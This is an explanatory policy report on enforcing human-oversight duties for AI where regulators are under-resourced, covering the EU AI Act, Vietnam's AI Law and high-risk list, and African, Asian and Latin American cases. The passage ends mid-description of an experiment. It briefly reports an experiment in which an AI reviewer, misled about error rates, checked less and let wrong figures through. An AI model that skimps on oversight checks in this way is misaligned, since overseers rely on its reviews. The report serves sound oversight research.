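# Can human-oversight requirements for AI be enforced where regulators have thin capacity?

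## What human-oversight rules require and what thin capacity means

In AI laws, human oversight is the duty to ensure that a person can understand, correct, override and stop an AI system while it is in use. The European Union included this duty in its AI Act of 2024. Several middle-income states (those the World Bank classifies as lower-middle or upper-middle income) are now writing similar duties into their own laws and policies, often with very few people to enforce them.

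Suppose a bank uses AI to score loan applications. When the system recommends a refusal, a loan officer opens the file, looks at the score and clicks "confirm". She does this two hundred times a day. On paper, a human made every decision. An inspector will find a job description, a training certificate and a log with her name beside each refusal, but can't tell from these whether she is deciding anything. If she never overturns the system's recommendations, the system may nearly always be right, or she may have stopped reading the files.

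Psychologists call the second possibility automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. The bank has working oversight if the officer catches and corrects a meaningful share of the system's errors, and nominal oversight if her role exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome. The paperwork can be identical in both cases, so a regulator needs another way to tell them apart.

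A high-risk AI system is one that a law subjects to stricter duties because its errors can seriously harm people's safety or rights. Loan scoring is a standard example. The provider is the organisation that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its work. Here the provider might be a software company and the deployer is the bank, though a bank that builds its own model is both. The split matters for oversight because even if the provider builds a good override button, the deployer can discourage the officer from using it by allowing only forty seconds per file and assigning a manager who dislikes overrides.

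### From the rule to a penalty

Enforcement runs through five steps, and a regulator can fail at any of them.

Enforcement begins with classifying the loan system as high-risk or not. The provider usually makes this decision first, by comparing its product with a list in the law. To review it, the regulator needs only a lawyer or two and someone who understands the product. It also needs the authority to overrule a provider that has classified its product out of the stricter rules, and a register of systems, without which it may never learn that the loan system exists.

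The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks before a system is used that it meets the law's requirements. Either the company does this itself, which is called self-certification, or an outside body does it. For outside assessments, each European state must appoint a "notifying authority". The authority does not test systems itself but designates private or public assessment bodies, which must be independent of the companies whose systems they assess (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, an outside assessment is compulsory only for some biometric systems and for AI inside products, such as medical devices, that already needed one. A loan-scoring system is neither, so its provider self-certifies.

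Self-certification appeals to poor regulators mainly because it costs the state almost nothing. Outside assessment requires enough qualified assessors and an office competent to judge them. Both routes also need an agreed technical standard, which even the EU has struggled to produce. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing last updated in October 2026, reports one published "harmonised standard" for high-risk systems, on quality management. (A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply.) The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and are still writing the rest, so certifiers have no harmonised standard for human oversight to test against.

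The next step is post-market inspection, in which someone examines the system in use. This step matters most for human oversight, because the provider signs the certificate before anyone can check whether a loan officer is paying attention. In Europe, a "market surveillance authority" does this job and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Marcelin notes that a separate authority may do it for financial institutions, and the Dutch draft law would use the central bank and the financial markets regulator, among others. That is sensible, since these regulators already visit banks. Inspection takes more staff time than any other step. It requires inspectors who can read a decision log and question an officer without her manager in the room, and a legal right to enter the premises.

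An inspection can miss a violation, because the inspector may see the certificate and the log, find both in order and leave. Many violations come to light through a rejected applicant, a journalist or an employee instead. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the European Commission has set up a confidential channel for AI company workers and another for users. Receiving tips takes little work, but someone has to read them and turn a few into evidence that would survive an appeal.

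The last step is the penalty, which requires lawyers, the power to fine or to order a system switched off, and a government willing to accept the consequences. For developers of the most advanced models, the EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and McNeil adds that the EU can shut a company out of its market. Penalising a ministry that breaks the rules with a benefits system is more awkward, because a fine moves public money from one account to another and the regulator may report to the same minister.

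The five steps multiply, and a little arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Suppose the law already covers the bank. Let *c* be the chance of an inspection in a given year, *d* the chance that an inspection exposes nominal oversight, and *s* the chance that a penalty follows. If the fine is *F* and the bank saves *G* a year by not paying for real review, then on a purely financial view the bank complies only when

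*c* × *d* × *s* × *F* > *G*

In an invented but not unrealistic example, inspections happen once every twenty years (*c* = 0.05), each has an even chance of spotting the problem (*d* = 0.5), and 40% of the cases found lead to a penalty (*s* = 0.4). The chance of a penalty in any given year is then 0.01, so the fine would have to be more than a hundred times the yearly saving from skipping real oversight to make skipping it a bad bet financially. Doubling the number of inspectors halves that multiple. But if inspectors see only paperwork, *d* is close to zero and hiring more of them makes almost no difference.

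Some banks comply because the law tells them to, because they fear a scandal more than a fine, or because wrongly refusing applicants loses them good customers. The formula describes the banks that wouldn't comply without enforcement.

### What thin capacity looks like when counted

Thin capacity means that a regulator has too few trained staff, too little money or too little authority to check more than a small share of those it regulates. The term is more useful as a set of things to count, though people tend to use it loosely as a polite way to call a country poor.

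The most basic measure is the number of inspectors per regulated site. If an authority has twelve officials, and six of them each complete twenty proper inspection visits a year, it makes 120 visits annually. With 2,400 deployers in the country, each can expect one visit every twenty years, which is where the 0.05 above came from. A "site" is harder to define for AI than for a factory, since a bank may run one model across three hundred branches, and without a register the number of deployers is a guess.

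Budget comes next, and recurring money for salaries matters far more than a launch grant. After that comes the number of technical staff who could test a model or notice that a log is missing entries, rather than total headcount. A checklist of legal powers covers whether the authority can enter premises, demand documents, interview employees, impose fines and suspend a system. Independence is harder to quantify, but some parts of it are visible, such as who appoints the head and can dismiss them, who funds the authority, and whether it also has the job of attracting AI investment. The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and to have adequate technical, financial and human resources, which is harder to achieve than to write into law.

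### The regulators so far

The most quoted number comes from Rwanda. Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, compare the US$76.5 million that Rwanda's national AI policy would cost over five years with the US$1.2 million the country had mobilised as of 2023, or about 1.6%. The ratio is striking but slightly unfair. The figures date from the weeks after the cabinet approved the policy, when The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reported that "at least" US$1.2 million was already funded or budgeted, so that amount was a minimum at the very start. The US$76.5 million also covers the entire policy, including its economic growth aims, so it does not show how much enforcement would cost.

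More money has since arrived for other purposes. The Gates Foundation committed US$7.5 million over three years to an AI hub in Kigali, and the sum has more than doubled, according to The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn*. The hub exists to develop and spread AI tools and doesn't inspect anyone.

Chowdhury and Das also wrote, in April 2026, that Rwanda's Responsible AI Office had yet to open. That point needs updating, and it may have been shaky to begin with. A technologist at the ICT ministry, Victor Muvunyi, told The New Times that the ministry had established an AI office. On 8 June 2026 the cabinet approved a full National AI Agency, a date given in Capmad's *Rwanda creates National AI Agency to steer its digital strategy*, and iAfrica reported that it takes over the work of the ministry's AI Office. So an office of some sort existed, whatever it managed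 to do. The new agency has to promote innovation, attract investment and strengthen governance all at once, which is exactly the mixture the independence count should flag. (Rwanda has also long sat in the World Bank's low-income group, one step below the states at issue here, so it is best read as the hard end of the range.)

Ghana is a middle-income country. Chowdhury and Das date its AI strategy to October 2023, with cabinet approval only in February 2026, and point out that the Responsible AI Office it promised does not exist. *Ghana Launches National AI Strategy to Drive Digital Transformation and Economic Growth* (2026), from Ghana's Ministry of Communications, dates the formal launch to 24 April 2026, five days before their article appeared. MyJoyOnline reported that the strategy recommends setting up an independent Responsible AI Authority within the first year of implementation,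 initially hosted by the Data Protection Commission. Counting from the launch, that year runs to April 2027, so the office was not yet overdue when they wrote. Hosting it at the Commission is a reasonable way to start without dedicated staff, because the Commission already has compliance staff. The plan also includes a National AI Fund that would start at 5 billion cedis, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President of Ghana launched National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2035*. But the strategy's headline aim is to add 500 billion cedis to GDP, so the fund cannot be assumed to pay for inspectors.

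Bangladesh has the most elaborate design and the least capacity to carry it out. Its policy for 2026–2030 proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers. Chowdhury and Das, former Bangladeshi civil servants who have seen how such bodies start, expect the main data governance authority to open with about a dozen officials on loan from the ICT Division, most with no background in machine learning. Policy Magazine's *Bangladesh's AI Moment* adds that this authority is not yet operating and has no timetable, and that the oversight committee needs an Act of Parliament, which nobody has drafted.

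Bangladesh's AI policy may still be only a draft. DigiBangla Tech's *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback* (2026) shows that the interim government published the text for comment in January 2026. In July, a minister in the new government was still describing an AI policy in preparation, according to The Financial Express' *Bangladesh drafting human-centric AI policy* (2026). The seven bodies are therefore proposals in a draft inherited from a previous government. Chowdhury and Das would prefer one well-funded regulator working on two or three sectors, and the staffing problem supports their view. They write that new regulators in Bangladesh start with officials on loan from other ministries instead of specialist hires, and all seven new bodies would need such loans.

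These cases look fairly typical. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scored twenty African countries on a twelve-point rubric and found that over half had published or drafted a national strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or monitoring to it.

The EU is the obvious comparison, and it has had trouble as well. Its central AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its safety unit, by the Commission's own answer to a parliamentary question, which Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported. In late July Stan put the unit that would use the new powers over advanced models at 36 people, and three days later McNeil reported an expansion of 38. Those may be additional staff or much the same team under another description. In October Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarising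 New York Times reporting, still gave about 40 for the safety unit. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030, a figure cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Those people won't inspect the bank, though, because the AI Office has sole charge of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, while checking a loan-scoring system falls mainly to national authorities. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name theirs. By the Future of Life Institute's count, nine of the 27 had named both of the authorities they needed by 17 June 2026, twelve had partly done so and six had named none. (Chowdhury and Das's lower figure of eight matches the Commission's March 2026 list of national contact points, which is a slightly different measure.) The European Commission notes in *Market surveillance authorities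 under AI Act* that it can open infringement proceedings against a state that missed the deadline. By contrast, all 27 have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, which can demand a company's documentation. These were mostly existing ombudsmen, equality bodies and data protection offices, so naming them took little work.

Rich states can also be late in setting up regulators. In 2026 the EU postponed its high-risk rules, partly because national governance wasn't ready. The new dates are December 2027 for uses such as loan scoring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A middle-income state that copies the EU text but brings it into force on the original schedule will have the duty without inspectors to enforce it, and its banks will quickly learn that nobody is checking.

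### Why look at smokestacks and pills

Hardly anyone has measured how well human-oversight duties work under a weak regulator, because the duties are too new. There is older evidence from pollution control and medicines regulation, where middle-income states have had demanding laws for decades but have often enforced them weakly. They relied on small inspectorates, company paperwork and private auditors, much as they are now preparing to do for AI. Researchers have been able to check the results by measuring chimney emissions or testing tablets bought from pharmacies, then comparing the readings with what the company or inspector recorded. Applying those findings to AI is an inference that assumes a bank responds to the risk of getting caught roughly as a factory does, and that someone can measure a loan officer's judgment as reliably as a probe measures dust. The second condition is much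 harder to meet.

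## How AI laws write the duty, and which systems escape it

An inspector can test a loan officer's judgment only if the law requires the bank to have someone exercise judgment. Whether it does depends on how the law words the oversight duty and which systems it covers. In Vietnam, a middle-income country with an AI law in force, coverage matters more than wording, because many systems leave the strict class as soon as a person approves their output.

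### The European model

The EU's AI Act splits the duty of human oversight between provider and deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider can build these measures into the product or leave some to the deployer. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two competent people must, with some exceptions, separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

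Article 26 covers the deployer. The bank must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The authority requirement is useful because a loan officer whose manager punishes overrides arguably lacks authority, even if she has been trained.

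An inspector can ask about each of these points, but the Act sets no numerical standards, such as a minimum time per file or a share of errors that the officer must catch. Article 14 also concerns what people are able to do, so a bank whose officer could reverse a refusal, but never does, has a decent argument that it complies. To argue otherwise, the inspector would have to rely on the word "effectively".

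Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes evaluating people's creditworthiness. For most uses on that list, providers certify their own systems through a procedure called "internal control". The provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. The maximum fine for breaching the oversight duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face the lower of the two.

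These requirements do not yet apply, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Vietnam's version of the duty

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Law 134/2025/QH15, took effect on 1 March 2026. It includes human oversight at three levels.

Article 4(2) sets out the general principle that people must keep the ability to control and intervene in all of an AI system's decisions and behaviours, whatever the system's risk. Article 7(4) prohibits obstructing, disabling or falsifying the human supervision mechanisms that the law prescribes. Article 14 adds specific duties for high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene, and the deployer must preserve the ability to intervene during use.

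Decree 142/2026, which took effect on 1 May, adds some detail. According to Nam Dương's legal advice column in the newspaper Lao Dong, *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, Article 15 requires providers to design and maintain monitoring and intervention mechanisms that suit the level of risk, and to tell deployers about safe operating conditions and known risks. Deployers must set up their own supervision mechanisms, watch for deviations and incidents, and notify the provider and the authorities if the system threatens serious harm.

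Unlike the European text, neither Article 14 of the law nor Article 15 of the decree mentions automation bias or requires the supervisor to have training, competence or authority. If an inspector asks whether an oversight mechanism exists, a bank can point to an override button and a named employee. To argue that the mechanism doesn't work, the inspector would have to rely on general phrases such as "suitable to the level of risk". If inspectors applied only the text, nominal oversight would probably pass more easily in Vietnam than in the EU.

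### Who classifies, who certifies

Vietnamese providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk before use. They have little to interpret when deciding whether a system is high-risk, since only systems on a list issued by the Prime Minister qualify, as Nam Dương explains in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* The provider is legally responsible for the accuracy of the classification. A deployer can use the provider's classification but must work with the provider to reclassify the system if a change of function creates new or higher risks.

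Providers of medium- and high-risk systems must prepare a file supporting the risk classification and notify Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) describes this as self-declaration, with the portal automatically generating an identification code and an electronic confirmation. The portal costs little to run and gives a ministry with few specialists a register of systems, which many regulators lack, but the code shows only that someone filled in the form.

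Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* gives 30 June 2026 as the deadline for operators of older systems to submit a notice and a transition plan through the portal. On 5 June, the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins reported that the portal had not launched and that nobody had announced a formal alternative.

High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment before use, and again after significant changes. Under Article 13 of the law, a registered or recognised outside body must assess any system that the Prime Minister marks for compulsory certification. Providers of other high-risk systems can do the assessment themselves or hire such a body. Either way, the provider must publish the results on the portal, according to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026). In May 2026 the firm also found it unclear which organisations were licensed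 to certify systems. Viet An Law notes that the authorities may require an independent assessment of a high-risk system, which gives them some power over self-assessment.

### The list of 46

The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), signed on 30 June, contains 46 entries in six sectors. Six entries require outside certification, and providers may assess the other 40 themselves. Each entry's description limits when it applies, and these limits matter more than the choice of assessor. In the English translation, 32 of the 46 entries apply only where nobody reviews, approves, confirms or supervises what the system does.

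| Sector | Entries | Provider may self-assess | Outside certification | Apply only without human review or supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Healthcare | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banking | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Transport | 31 | 31 | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 6 | 32 |

The last column involves some judgment. It leaves out an entry on self-driving vehicles, because lacking supervision is only one of two ways a system can meet that entry. It also leaves out a system that supports orders to stop building work near airports "without an on-site inspection", because an inspection is close to a human check but isn't quite an approval. Counting such cases differently would change the total by one or two.

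Transport accounts for two-thirds of the list, and 25 of the 31 transport entries concern aviation, including tasks as specific as assigning boarding gates and deciding how much fuel to load. Hiring, insurance and medical diagnosis don't appear, and the two healthcare entries both concern surgical systems and robots. A model that reads chest X-rays or ranks job applicants therefore falls outside the high-risk class, whether or not a doctor or recruiter looks at its output. Article 6 of the law lets ministries set their own requirements for AI in their sectors, so the health ministry could fill part of this gap.

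The condition about human review is understandable. Viet An Law's summary of the decree lists the degree of automation and the capacity for human supervision among the criteria for high risk. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* adds that the framework is meant to stop AI systems from improperly replacing the people who hold legal powers and responsibilities. If an air traffic controller approves every instruction, the controller can catch a software error before it reaches a pilot. A state with few inspectors has good reason to concentrate on systems without this check.

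That reasoning depends on the controller or credit officer actually checking. Under the list, the presence of a reviewer is a reason to apply fewer rules, even though an oversight duty is meant to ensure that the reviewer does the review.

### Taking a lending system off the list

The banking entry on credit decisions shows how this works. It covers a system that scores applicants, assesses their ability to repay and automatically decides whether to lend, but only if all three of these conditions hold:

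- The system makes the final decision to approve or reject the credit.
- The bank uses that decision directly to grant credit or pay out a loan, without independent approval by a credit officer.
- The loan reaches a threshold that the State Bank of Vietnam sets.

If the bank in the opening example removed its loan officer and let the software approve and refuse large loans by itself, all three conditions would hold and the system would be high-risk. The provider would then have to assess its conformity, notify the ministry and design it for human intervention.

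Then the bank brings the officer back. She sees each recommendation, clicks "confirm" and moves on to the next file. If her click counts as independent approval, the system no longer meets the second condition and is no longer high-risk, even though the software and its errors haven't changed.

This exit takes little staff time. At forty seconds a file, the loan officer can confirm two hundred loans in about two hours and fifteen minutes, compared with fifty hours at fifteen minutes a file. (These times are invented to illustrate the incentive.) A bank that wants to avoid the high-risk rules has a strong reason to choose the faster review, unless someone checks what the officer does.

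The word "independent" is the best legal defence against this, because an officer who sees only a score and must accept it isn't approving anything independently in the ordinary sense. But the list doesn't define the term, and the provider applies it first. The State Bank or the ministry could close much of the gap with a short definition requiring, for instance, that the officer sees the applicant's file, has the power to disagree and has enough time to do so.

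The second condition, which refers to granting credit and paying out loans, may let another kind of system escape the duty. Suppose officers carefully review every loan the bank is about to make, while the software refuses everyone else automatically. Rejected applicants would never reach a human. But in the English wording, at least, no credit goes out without independent approval, so the bank can argue that its system is outside the entry. A regulator could answer that the first condition expressly mentions rejection, and that the drafters can't have meant to protect the bank's money but not the applicant. The regulator's reading seems to fit the purpose better, though the bank has a reasonable argument from the wording. Systems that handle only loans below the State Bank's threshold are clearly outside the entry.

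### What remains after the exit

A lending system that leaves the high-risk class would probably be classed as low-risk. Medium risk covers systems that can confuse or manipulate users who don't realise they are dealing with AI. Atsumi & Sakai's *Key Highlights of the Decree Implementing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls that condition broad and not clearly defined, so some cases will be arguable. But the law defines a user as someone who interacts with the system or uses its outputs. Here that is the loan officer, who knows the score comes from a machine.

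In practice, the ministry loses track of the system. Providers of low-risk systems don't have to notify anyone, although the law encourages them to publish basic information. They don't need a file explaining the classification either, so an inspector who later questions it may find no record of the reasoning. Authorities inspect high-risk systems periodically or when there are signs of a violation. They inspect low-risk systems after an incident or a complaint, or when they see a particular need to check safety.

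The bank also escapes a rule on compensation. Under Article 29(2), the deployer of a high-risk system must compensate people for damage even if it managed and operated the system correctly. That liability could have given the bank a strong incentive of its own to catch errors through real review. If a system is not high-risk, an applicant has to rely on the ordinary rules of civil liability.

Some duties survive:

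- The Article 4(2) principle still requires human control over all AI systems, and Decision 33 repeats it.
- Providers and deployers must explain a low-risk system on request when there are signs of a violation or of an effect on people's rights.
- They must also report serious incidents, which include serious infringements of people's rights. Viet An Law puts the deadline at 72 hours for emergencies and five working days for other cases.

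One wrongly refused loan is unlikely to count as a serious incident. Thousands of refusals concentrated in one ethnic group might, but someone would have to notice the pattern first.

Article 7(4) may be the most useful of the surviving rules. A bank that tells its officer to confirm everything, then presents her clicks as human approval, could fairly be accused of falsifying a supervision mechanism. But the article protects mechanisms "as prescribed in this Law", and the detailed prescriptions in Article 14 apply only to high-risk systems. The ministry would have to argue either that the general principle in Article 4 counts as a prescription, or that the officer's approval was never independent and so the system remained high-risk. The second argument looks stronger because it relies on the bank's own claim to be outside the high-risk list. Both arguments need evidence of the officer's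 daily work.

Complaints might supply that evidence, but applicants are poorly equipped to make them. The Saigon Times observed in May 2026 that it is unclear under Vietnamese law whether people can refuse to have AI process their case, with loans as one example, and that mechanisms for requesting a review are lacking. Complaints are a poor substitute for periodic inspections when applicants don't know that software produced the refusal and can't demand a review.

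Adding a signature relieves a state body of less of the duty than it does a bank. Article 27 makes official decision-makers responsible for reviewing the AI results they use, whatever the system's class. An agency must also prepare an impact assessment, which must cover human supervision, for any system with significant effects on human rights, social justice or public interests.

The list has a better design in its entries on benefits for ethnic minorities. A system that makes the final decision on who qualifies needs outside certification. If an official makes that decision based on the system's scores, a separate entry keeps the system high-risk but requires only self-assessment. The same approach would work for lending, with one entry for automatic decisions and another for scores that a credit officer relies on. The education entries also keep an exam-marking system in the high-risk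 class if its results are the official basis for grades, even when a teacher signs them off.

### Inspectors, fines and dates

The Ministry of Science and Technology leads enforcement, sharing the work with other ministries and provincial People's Committees (the local governments). During an inspection, companies must hand over technical files, logs and training data. The authorities must publish their conclusions and any sanctions. This is a good rule for a state with few inspectors, because a published finding can worry banks that the inspectors never visit. But the government's role covers both inspection and developing the country's AI infrastructure, so the independence problem described earlier applies here too.

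Vietnam's AI Law leaves the size of fines to the government. Decree 142 doesn't set any amounts, according to *Decree 142/2026/NĐ-CP AI Law Compliance*, a page by the compliance software company AesirX. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) reports fines of up to 200 million dong (about US$7,700) from 22 December 2026 for violations in the digital technology industry. Those fines fall under a related area of law, so 200 million dong isn't necessarily the maximum for breaching the AI Law.

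Vietnam's general limits on fines still give a sense of scale. In September 2026, lawmakers debated raising the maximum administrative fine for organisations to 3 billion dong (about US$115,500), and Viet Nam News' *Lawmakers call for caution over higher administrative fines* (2026) reported concern that this was high relative to what businesses could pay. At the enforcement formula's invented odds of a 1% chance of a penalty each year, a fine of that size would outweigh savings of only US$1,155 a year, well short of a credit officer's wages. If fines stay at this level, suspension is the power that matters. Article 10(6) lets authorities halt a system after finding a dishonest declaration, and a bank that can't process loans for a month loses far more than the fine.

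The deadlines for listed systems are still ahead. Systems already running before 15 August 2026 must comply before 1 September 2027 if they are in healthcare, education or finance, and before 1 March 2027 in other sectors. Systems that start within six months of 15 August also have until 1 March 2027, so a bank that launched its lending system in October 2026 must comply six months before a competitor whose system was running before 15 August. The authorities can stop a dangerous system in the meantime. Although the law has been in force since March 2026, no one can yet judge the high-risk rules by their results.

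### Why a signature doesn't work the same way in Europe

The European Commission took a different position in its draft guidelines of May 2026, under which human involvement does not change a system's classification. A credit-scoring system on Annex III stays high-risk however many loan officers the bank has. Article 26 therefore still applies, and the officers' work is part of what the bank must get right to comply. Commission guidelines don't bind courts, even once final, but the Act itself supports the same result for lending.

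The Act has its own exemption, Article 6(3), under which a system on Annex III can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or only prepares material for an assessment. Classification therefore still depends partly on what people do, and software that tidies the language of an officer's completed decision can be treated differently from software that tells her what to decide. But the exemption doesn't cover any system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation, as loan-scoring systems do. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the product, which gives an inspector something to challenge.

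Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which gave companies a reason to put a person at the end of the process. In the December 2023 SCHUFA case, which concerned a German credit agency, the European Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the formal decision. A Vietnamese court or regulator could read "independent approval" similarly, though nothing obliges it to.

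The European approach costs more to run because it keeps many systems in the high-risk class even when people really do make the decisions, and somebody has to supervise those systems. A regulator with a dozen officials may be unable to inspect a class that includes nearly every lender. The benefits entries in Vietnam's list suggest a workable compromise, in which systems with human approval stay on the register but face lighter checks. The regulator would at least know which banks rely on a credit officer's click, and could visit a few of them.

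### Brazil, Peru and Kazakhstan

Brazil's bill 2338/2023 is closer to the European model. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but it is still before the Chamber of Deputies, so it creates no duties yet. The Senate's text requires human supervision of high-risk systems and gives people affected by them a right to contest a decision and have a person review it. That right could matter a good deal where the regulator is weak, because rejected applicants can require a review without waiting for an inspector. But reviewers could end up approving the system's decisions without examining them. Companies would do the risk classification and impact assessments themselves. The data protection authority would coordinate enforcement with sector regulators such as the central bank, much as financial supervisors are involved in the EU. The maximum fine would be 50 million reais per violation, with a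 limit for companies of 2% of their group's turnover in Brazil.

Peru and Kazakhstan already have rules in force. Peru's 2025 regulation, which implements a 2023 AI law, requires human oversight of high-risk uses and puts the government's digital transformation secretariat in charge. Kazakhstan's law took effect in January 2026, and its ministry for artificial intelligence and digital development is the lead body. Unlike the EU, neither country ties its fines to a company's worldwide turnover, so a large foreign provider has less to fear from them. In both countries, as in Rwanda, the lead body is also responsible for promoting digital technology.

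## How to tell working oversight from a formality

An inspector in Hanoi checking whether a loan officer's approval is "independent" and one in Rome checking whether her review is "effective" both have to find out what she does when the software is wrong. Rejected applicants can rarely help. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to Combat the Code* (2025) observes that once a government body in Britain claims meaningful human oversight of an automated decision, the people affected find the claim virtually impossible to disprove, because the body holds the information. An inspector can demand the files and watch the officer work, but has to know what to look for.

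### What a reviewer needs

To catch errors, the officer needs information, time, skill and the authority to change the outcome. She also needs an employer that doesn't punish her for using that authority.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as signal detection, in which a reviewer looks for cues that something is wrong. The cues have to be available, and she has to notice them and interpret them correctly. If her screen shows only a score and the word "refuse", she has no cue to find. If it shows the applicant's payslip beside the income figure the software used, she can see that someone left a zero off the figure.

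Time is the easiest condition to check if the log records when the reviewer opened and closed each file. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, proposes comparing the median review time with the time available for each decision. The time available should exceed what a competent reviewer needs. If a careful credit review takes fifteen minutes and the median is forty seconds, the inspector has strong evidence, before opening any files, that many reviews were not careful.

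The same paper recommends testing reviewers periodically to see whether they can still catch faults without the machine's help. Gaube and colleagues explain that this is necessary because relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. After ten years of automatic scoring, a bank may employ loan officers who have never assessed a loan from scratch.

Even without a hostile manager, overriding the software can be risky for the officer. If she approves a loan against its advice and the borrower defaults, she can be blamed for the loss, but if she confirms a wrong refusal, probably nobody finds out. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can also discourage overrides by rewarding quick acceptance. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for language-model applications, adds that review depends on the institution's willingness to accept the consequences of an override.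 *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) criticises the EU's AI Act for lacking rules on how organisations arrange oversight and how long one person should do it.

A small model shows how much the officer's own incentives can change her behaviour. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long a sensible worker would spend checking an AI's output. Let *q* be the share of outputs that are wrong and *κ* the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. Repairing the error takes *R* minutes, and missing it costs somebody *c* minutes later. Checking pays only if *q* is above the threshold

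*q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is *κ* × ln(*q*/*q*†). With Lijo's example values (*κ* = 5, *R* = 10, *c* = 600), the threshold is an error rate of about 0.85%, so a worker should spend a little over four minutes on each output of a system that errs 2% of the time. But most of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the applicant. If the officer bears only a tenth of it, *c* falls to 60, the threshold rises to 10%, and her best choice is not to check at all, even if she is neither lazy nor biased.

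A loan officer's beliefs about the system's accuracy also matter. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking AI-written briefs, so the result may not apply to people. When told that the writer's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. If loan officers react similarly, a provider that overstates its system's accuracy could weaken their review.

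### Whether people catch the errors

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) was the first full statement of this critique. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggested that people mostly couldn't. People followed bad advice, and when they overrode an algorithm, they often made the decision worse. Green worried more that the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person is nominally in charge, then blame that person when the algorithm goes wrong.

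Later experiments mostly support the first part of this argument. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read scans with an AI's suggested rating beside them. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so experience helped a lot, but even they misjudged more than half of the scans when the suggestion was wrong.

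Some of this may not be specific to AI. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. A bank that adds a second officer to check the first could therefore have the same problem.

Small obstacles also discourage corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. An inspector can check for such obstacles at the bank by comparing the steps needed to confirm a recommendation with those needed to override it. If confirming takes one click while overriding requires a written reason and a manager's approval,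 the process encourages reviewers to confirm.

The experiment closest to the loan officer's job comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money, and trained AI models to predict the results. They then asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to lend to or hire from 12 pairs of these participants.

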